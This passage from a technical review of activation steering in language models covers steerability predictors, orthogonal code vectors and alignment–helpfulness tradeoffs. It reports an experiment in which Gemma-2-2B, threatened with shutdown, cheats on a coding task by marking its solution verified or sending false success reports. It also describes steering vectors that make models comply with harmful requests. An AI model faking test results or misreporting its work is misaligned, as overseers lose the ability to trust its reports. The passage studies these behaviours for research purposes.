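At equal coherence, the original kind of persona vector produced less than half as much of the trait as a prompt did. Accepting a coherence of 80 raised its scores to between 46 and 75, so a large part of its apparent strength came at the expense of coherence. The trained method matched the prompt in the two Llama models and clearly beat it in Qwen. But coherence is only a partial check on general ability, because a fluent answer can still contain worse reasoning. Yang and colleagues found that the same trained method measurably reduced performance on their broader set of tests.

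### The main results side by side

A dash means that the study's main results include no such comparison.

| Study and concept | Model | Method | Effect | Side effect | Comparison with a prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: social and political bias | Claude 3 Sonnet | SAE features | Anti-abortion answers up 50% with one feature, age bias down 17% with another | A gender feature raised age bias by 13%; knowledge declined outside −5 to 5 | Similar precision in a small trial |
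| Wu and colleagues: 500 concepts per layer | Gemma-2, 2B and 9B | Difference in means | Score of 0.239 out of 2 | Less relevant answers at higher coefficients | Prompt better, at 0.894 |
| Yang and colleagues: 500 concepts | Gemma-2, 2B and 9B | Trained vector, strength set per token | Concept grade up 1.20 and 1.30 points | Average damage of 0.11 and 0.12 | Stronger effect than a prompt, but more damage |
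| Davarmanesh and colleagues: 512 fears, places, personas, experts and moods | Llama-3.1-8B | Attention-guided vector | About 95% of concepts steered | – | – |
| Stolfo and colleagues: answer format | Four models, up to 9B | Difference in means, adjusted per token | From about 10% to about 30% compliance | Slightly lower quality, occasional nonsense | Prompt better, at 62 to 86% |
| Heyman and Vandeputte: three character traits | Three models, 3B to 8B | Difference in means | Trait score of 29 to 35 out of 100 | None in coherence, which they held equal | Prompt better, at 72 to 96 |
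| Heyman and Vandeputte: the same traits | The same models | Trained vector, strength set per token | Trait score of 84 to 96 | None in coherence, which they held equal | Slightly better than a prompt in two models, clearly better in one |

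## Why some concepts respond to steering and others do not

Some concepts that looked impossible to steer became steerable once researchers took the activation from a better token. But even when researchers use the same method for every concept, some concepts respond far more strongly than others. A steering vector that works on average can also fail on many individual inputs.

### Vectors that push the wrong way

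Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, tested difference-in-means vectors for 40 behaviors. Each vector's effect varied greatly between questions. On some questions, which they call anti-steerable, the vector had the opposite of its intended effect.

Steerability was strongly correlated between models, so a behavior that was hard to steer in one was usually hard to steer in another. Tan and colleagues conclude that steering is unreliable partly because of the dataset, not just the model.

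In his master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Joschka Braun investigated why some concepts respond to steering and others do not. He tested Llama-2-7B-Chat on 36 sets of multiple-choice questions, with each set covering one behavior. One set tests whether the model prefers small immediate rewards to larger delayed ones, such as 10 dollars now or 100 dollars after a week.

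Braun made each contrast pair by following the same question with each of its two answers, and recorded the activation at the answer letter. The Fraunhofer group used the same kind of pair to compute its security vectors. Braun averaged the difference between the two activations over 250 pairs per behavior to get a steering vector, then tested it on 500 other questions. Steering made the target answer less likely on about a third of all test questions, and this share ranged from 3 to 50 per cent depending on the behavior.

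### Pairs that point in different directions

Braun's first explanation is that the contrast pairs for some behaviors don't agree on a direction. For each pair, let dᵢ be the activation with the concept minus the activation without it. The steering vector v is the average of all the dᵢ. Directional agreement is then the mean cosine between the individual differences and their average:

agreement = average of cos(dᵢ, v)

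It is 1 if all the differences point the same way, and close to 0 if most are at right angles to the vector.

The three differences from the earlier comparison of PCA and difference in means, (2, −5), (2, −1) and (2, 3), have the average (2, −1). Their cosines with this average are 0.75, 1 and 0.12, so the agreement is 0.62. The differences (2, −2), (2, −1) and (2, 0) have the same average, but their cosines with it are 0.95, 1 and 0.89, so the agreement is 0.95. Both sets therefore give the same steering vector, and nobody could tell from the vector alone that it describes the second set of pairs much better than the first.

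Across the 36 behaviors, higher agreement went with larger steering effects and fewer questions on which the vector backfired. Both relationships were statistically significant. In the six behaviors hardest to steer, the differences were widely scattered, and some were at right angles to the vector.

Braun compared seven kinds of training prompt and found that none steered clearly better than the others, even though some made the pairs agree considerably more. The prompts that raised agreement began with an instruction to show or avoid the behavior, or with five worked examples. With two of them, a vector from just ten pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the vector from the full set for most behaviors.

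Agreement among the differences between paired examples seems useful for predicting which behaviors will respond to steering, but raising it artificially doesn't make a behavior respond better. One possible reason is that giving every pair the same instruction adds the same shift to every difference. This makes the differences more alike, but the part that comes from the behavior itself may vary as much as before.

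For code, this fits Yan and Yao's finding that steering worked best on faults that usually have the same repair. If correctness lies along a single axis, as the ICML study of Qwen2.5-Coder claims, pairs with very different bugs should show high agreement. Checking this takes little compute because it requires only the activations used to compute the vector.

### Groups that overlap

Braun's second predictor is how well the two groups of activations separate. He projected the activations onto the steering vector and divided the distance between the two averages by the typical spread within a group. Behaviors with well-separated groups were easier to steer, while the groups overlapped considerably for behaviors that were hard to steer.

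Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, tested this idea on more models, with a slightly different measure called the signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR = ‖v‖² / (scatter with the concept + scatter without it)

A group's scatter is the sum of the variances of the numbers in its activations. In the first section's example, the correct programs were at (3, 1) and (5, 1) and the faulty ones at (1, 2) and (3, 2), so v = (2, −1) and ‖v‖² = 5. Each group has a variance of 1 in the first number and 0 in the second, so the scatters add up to 2 and the ratio is 5/2 = 2.5. If the correct programs were at (1, 1) and (7, 1) and the faulty ones at (−1, 2) and (5, 2), the vector would be the same, but each group's variance in the first number would be 9 and the ratio would be only 5/18, about 0.28.

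They used six open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and 38 datasets on personality, truthfulness and safety. Half of each dataset supplied the vector and the ratio, and the other half measured steerability, defined as how steeply the preference for the target answer rises with the coefficient. They did this at many layers, and each combination of dataset and layer counted as one observation. The correlations with steerability were:

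| Measure | Range over the six models | All models, adjusted for layer | All models, adjusted for dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 0.69 to 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Directional agreement | 0.63 to 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Number of dimensions the differences occupy | 0.16 to 0.39 | 0.07 | 0.33 |

The adjustments matter because some layers are better for steering than others whatever the concept, and that alone could produce a correlation. Across all the models, the signal-to-noise ratio had a correlation of 0.76 with steerability, accounting for about 58 per cent of the variation. This is a strong result for a measure available before steering, though it leaves much of the variation unexplained.

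To find out why the ratio predicts success, Bhattarai and Alhanai made artificial activations from a known concept direction and random combinations of other directions, then computed a steering vector from them. The ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the cosine between the steering vector and the true direction. Its correlation with the number of other active features was much weaker, at −0.33. They conclude that good separation indicates that the pairs have recovered the right direction.

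In the artificial data, however, the other directions are random noise unrelated to the concept. This may not be true of real pairs, for example if the faulty programs are consistently longer than the correct ones. Low separation is therefore a good reason to expect steering to fail, but high separation may only mean that the pairs differ consistently in something other than the concept.

Bhattarai and Alhanai also caution that their evidence is correlational and comes only from multiple-choice questions. They didn't test whether the better-separated concepts could be steered without making the model's writing less fluent.

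### A probe for cheating that doesn't stop it

Good separation also doesn't guarantee that the model uses the direction to decide what to do. *Emotion steering moves cheat*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, describes an unusually clear mismatch between detection and control. The post is one author's unreviewed work on one small model, and the page carries the forum's automatic rejection notice for text written with a language model, so the results are weak evidence, though the design is useful.

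The model, Gemma-2-2B, had no special training to cheat. According to the prompt, it had failed seven of eight attempts at a coding task and would be shut down if it failed the last one. It could keep trying honestly or fake a success, for example by setting a variable that marks the solution as verified. Another language model classified each response as cheating or not cheating.

The author computed vectors for calm and confidence from pairs of short stories, then added or subtracted them together. The percentage of responses that cheated depended on how the prompt let the model cheat:

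| Way to cheat | Vectors subtracted | Unsteered | Vectors added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set a "verified" variable | 4 | 26 | 44 |
| Copy the answer from a stored file | 0 | 46 | 8 |
| Send a false success report | – | 56 | 43 |

In the first scenario, steering with the vectors in one direction raised cheating and steering in the other lowered it. In the second, both directions lowered it, so testing only one scenario would have been misleading. A vector from stories about authorised and unauthorised actions worked better, moving cheating in the expected direction in seven of nine settings. In the most responsive setting, the cheating rate was 20 per cent with the vector subtracted, 65 per cent without steering and 72 per cent with the vector added.

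The author then trained probes to recognise cheating from the model's activations, and subtracted a probe's direction from its activations at every token while it wrote new responses. Averaged across three settings, the cheating rate changed by 0 points according to one judge and fell by 9 according to another. Almost all of the 9-point fall came from one setting, where the rate fell by 30 points.

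A probe can fail in this way if it detects a consequence of the decision. Once the model has written the line that fakes the result, its activations contain information about that line. Removing that information won't undo a choice the model has already made. This would also explain why the signal was strongest about halfway through the cheating responses.

The experiment can't establish the author's broader conclusion that adding directions works while suppressing them doesn't. Using the authorisation vector with a negative coefficient also subtracts a direction, and it reduced cheating. The successful and unsuccessful interventions used different directions at different layers, so the more likely explanation is that the probe's direction was a poor choice for steering, as probe directions were in AxBench.

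The measurements were also noisy. Each setting had only 30 to 50 responses. In one set of unsuppressed responses, the first judge classed 80 per cent as cheating and the second classed 33 per cent. The experiment can rule out a large, consistent effect of suppression, but not a moderate effect in one setting.

Other probes in the same study read the activation at the end of the prompt, before the model responded. Their AUC was 0.80 to 0.90 when the test examples came from the same conditions as the training examples. On a condition left out of training, such as one scenario with one steering strength, their AUC fell to between 0.49 and 0.52, no better than chance. The probes detected conditions in which cheating was common, much as some correctness probes detect easy tasks.

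Removing a sparse autoencoder feature associated with cheating raised the cheating rate by about 25 points, and so did strengthening it. If the feature controlled cheating, the two changes should have had opposite effects, so both probably disrupted the model's reasoning instead. Steering in both directions is a simple check that would be useful for code features too.

### Hundreds of vectors with the same effect

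A vector that works may be only one of several that steer a model toward the same concept. In 2024 a researcher took Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat, an open model with 1.8 billion parameters, and a vector of length 7 that made it answer ordinary questions with Python code. The researcher then used optimisation to find a second vector, at right angles to the first, that had nearly the same effect on a later layer. The researcher repeated the process, requiring each new vector to be at right angles to all the earlier ones.

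The model's activations have 2,048 numbers, so there can be at most 2,048 such vectors. More than 800 of them made the model write code, mostly in Python but sometimes in other languages. After roughly the thousandth vector, most outputs were no longer code.

Readers of the forum where the researcher published this result suggested that there might be only one true code direction, with each of the 800 vectors pointing slightly towards it. In three dimensions, for example, the vectors (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) are at right angles to one another, yet each has a cosine of 0.58 with the diagonal (1, 1, 1). If the diagonal were the code direction, steering along any of the three could work.

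Only a limited number of orthogonal vectors can overlap with the same direction in this way, because the squares of their cosines with that direction add up to at most 1. If each had a cosine of 0.3, as the first version of the explanation assumed, there could be at most 11, because 11 × 0.09 is 0.99. If 800 vectors all have the same cosine, it can be at most about 0.035. That overlap is very small, though the new vectors were also longer than the original, with lengths of up to about 20.

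If the vectors work because they share a single code direction, their average should steer about as well as each does alone, since its component along that direction is the average of theirs. But when the researcher steered with the average of the first 20 vectors, the model wrote no code, which is evidence against a single shared direction.

Another reader pointed out that averaging also makes the vectors shorter. The average of n vectors at right angles, each of length L, has length L/√n. For 20 vectors of length 20, that is about 4.5, and individual vectors had already stopped working when the researcher shortened them to 7. When the researcher multiplied the averages by √n to restore their length, the model produced code again, so the vectors can be combined. But the simple explanation still doesn't account for why the short average failed, since it should already have had enough of the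 code direction to work.

Another possible explanation is that later layers turn very different inputs into similar activations. One reader added various coding vectors at layer 8 and found that the resulting activations at layer 16 pointed in similar directions, whereas those from random vectors did not. This shows that the network can turn many different changes into similar activations, but not how it ordinarily decides to write code, because the search for these vectors was designed to produce the similarity.

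A successful steering experiment shows that one change to the model is *sufficient* to produce an effect, but this alone doesn't establish where the concept is located. Two groups could publish security vectors at right angles to each other, and both vectors could work. To claim that a concept is located in a direction, researchers also need evidence that the model uses that direction on ordinary inputs, and that removing it removes the concept while leaving other abilities intact.

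So the angle between two vectors is also weak evidence of whether they have the same effect. Across the different kinds of prompt, Braun's vectors for the same behavior had similar average effects, although their cosine similarities ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. In the cheating study, the author made three versions of the authorisation vector from different stories. The second had a cosine similarity of 0.67 with the first and barely steered, while the third had a cosine similarity of 0.60 with the first and worked well. This is another reason for caution about the low cosine similarities between security and correctness vectors.

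### Why more strength eventually makes things worse

Even with a good steering vector, a concept may respond too weakly to justify the loss of performance on unrelated tasks. In *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*, Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024) found that, for moderate values of the steering coefficient α, the desired behavior increases roughly in proportion to α, while performance on unrelated tasks falls roughly in proportion to α².

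The steering vector consistently raises the scores of answers that show the desired behavior, so doubling α roughly doubles the benefit. On an unrelated question, its effect on an answer's score doesn't depend on whether the answer is right. It raises some scores and lowers others, and for small changes these effects nearly cancel.

Suppose the right answer to a question has weight 2 and two wrong answers have weight 1 each, so the model is right with probability 2/4, or 50 per cent. Steering raises the score of one wrong answer by x and lowers the other by x, which multiplies their weights by eˣ and e⁻ˣ:

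probability of the right answer = 2 / (2 + eˣ + e⁻ˣ)

The probability falls by 0.12 points with x = 0.1 and by 0.50 points with x = 0.2, so doubling the push makes the loss about four times as large. With x = 1, the loss is 10.7 points.

If the benefit is bα and the harm is cα², the net gain is

N(α) = bα − cα²

Its slope is b − 2cα, which is zero at the best coefficient:

α = b/(2c)

The net gain there is b²/(4c), and at twice that coefficient it is back to zero. Take a vector with b = 6 and c = 2, both in percentage points:

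| α | Benefit | Harm | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| 1.5 | 9 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 12 | 8 | 4 |
| 3 | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| 4 | 24 | 32 | −8 |

The best coefficient is 1.5. For a concept that responds half as strongly, with b = 3 and the same c, it is 0.75, and the net gain is only 1.1 points. Halving the response cuts the achievable gain to a quarter because the best coefficient also halves. This may be why moderate differences in how well vectors work can look like a sharp division between steerable and unsteerable concepts.

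Results from the Fraunhofer security vector allow a rough comparison of the formula with real code. In Llama-3.1-8B, secure-pass@1 rose by 3.2 points at α = 1 and fell by 1.3 points at α = 3, relative to no steering. The formula fits both values with b ≈ 5.0 and c ≈ 1.8, which puts the best coefficient at about 1.4, with a gain of about 3.5 points. But two measurements can't test a formula with two unknowns, and it fails badly for negative coefficients. At α = −2 it predicts a loss of 17 points, but the measured loss was 2.1. The formula explains why a small coefficient is usually best, but the effect of a given coefficient still has to be measured.

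The benefit isn't always linear either. Wolf and colleagues score behavior from −1, when every answer is undesired, to +1, when every answer is desired. Under their assumptions, the score after steering is at least

tanh(kα + arctanh(B₀))

where B₀ is the score without steering and k depends on the model and the vector. This curve is steep in the middle and flat at both ends. With kα = 1, a behavior that the model shows 25 per cent of the time rises to at least 71 per cent. One that it shows 0.5 per cent of the time is only guaranteed to rise to 3.6 per cent. A rare behavior therefore needs a larger coefficient before it responds much, and by then the damage may be severe. For correctness, this would fit the expectation that a vector helps mainly on tasks the model already sometimes solves, though writing a whole program is much more complicated than choosing one answer.

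Experiments on Llama 2 13B and its chat version tested the theory with vectors for harmful and racist behavior. The behavior scores followed the predicted curve, and a steering coefficient of 2.5 was enough to change them from negative to positive. Accuracy on MMLU fell only moderately at that strength. Coding performance on HumanEval was best with almost no steering and fell along the predicted parabola in either direction, even though the vectors were unrelated to code.

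The result for damage assumes that the vector affects unrelated answers at random. If a concept shares part of its representation with coding ability, the damage can grow faster, or the vector can help at first. The quadratic rule also applies only to fairly small coefficients, since accuracy can't fall below zero.

### Side effects outside the task

Some side effects go well beyond lower accuracy. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) trained a copy of a model on insecure programs and recorded both models' activations on the same prompts. They used the average difference as a steering vector, adding it to the original model's activations while it answered requests mostly unrelated to programming.

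With the vector added, the model often complied with harmful requests it would normally refuse. Earlier researchers had found a similar effect when they trained models on insecure code, and called it emergent misalignment. Cao and colleagues tested six open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and in all of them the vector caused more of this behavior than the training it came from.

The effect was strongest at a moderate coefficient. In the main model, the share of answers that were both harmful and coherent rose from 0.3 per cent at α = 1 to 37 per cent at α = 2.5, then fell to zero at α = 5. Almost none of the answers at α = 5 made sense, so measuring only the harmful share would have made a broken model look safe.

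Vectors from training on secure code had no comparable effect, so the problem depends on what the vector contains and not just on steering itself. The vectors in the code studies come from pairs of programs or prompts, whereas the difference between two models can contain anything the extra training changed. Subtracting an ordinary security vector may therefore not have the same result. If it did, pass rates and security warnings would not reveal it, so anyone who steers a coding assistant also needs to test how it answers requests unrelated to code.
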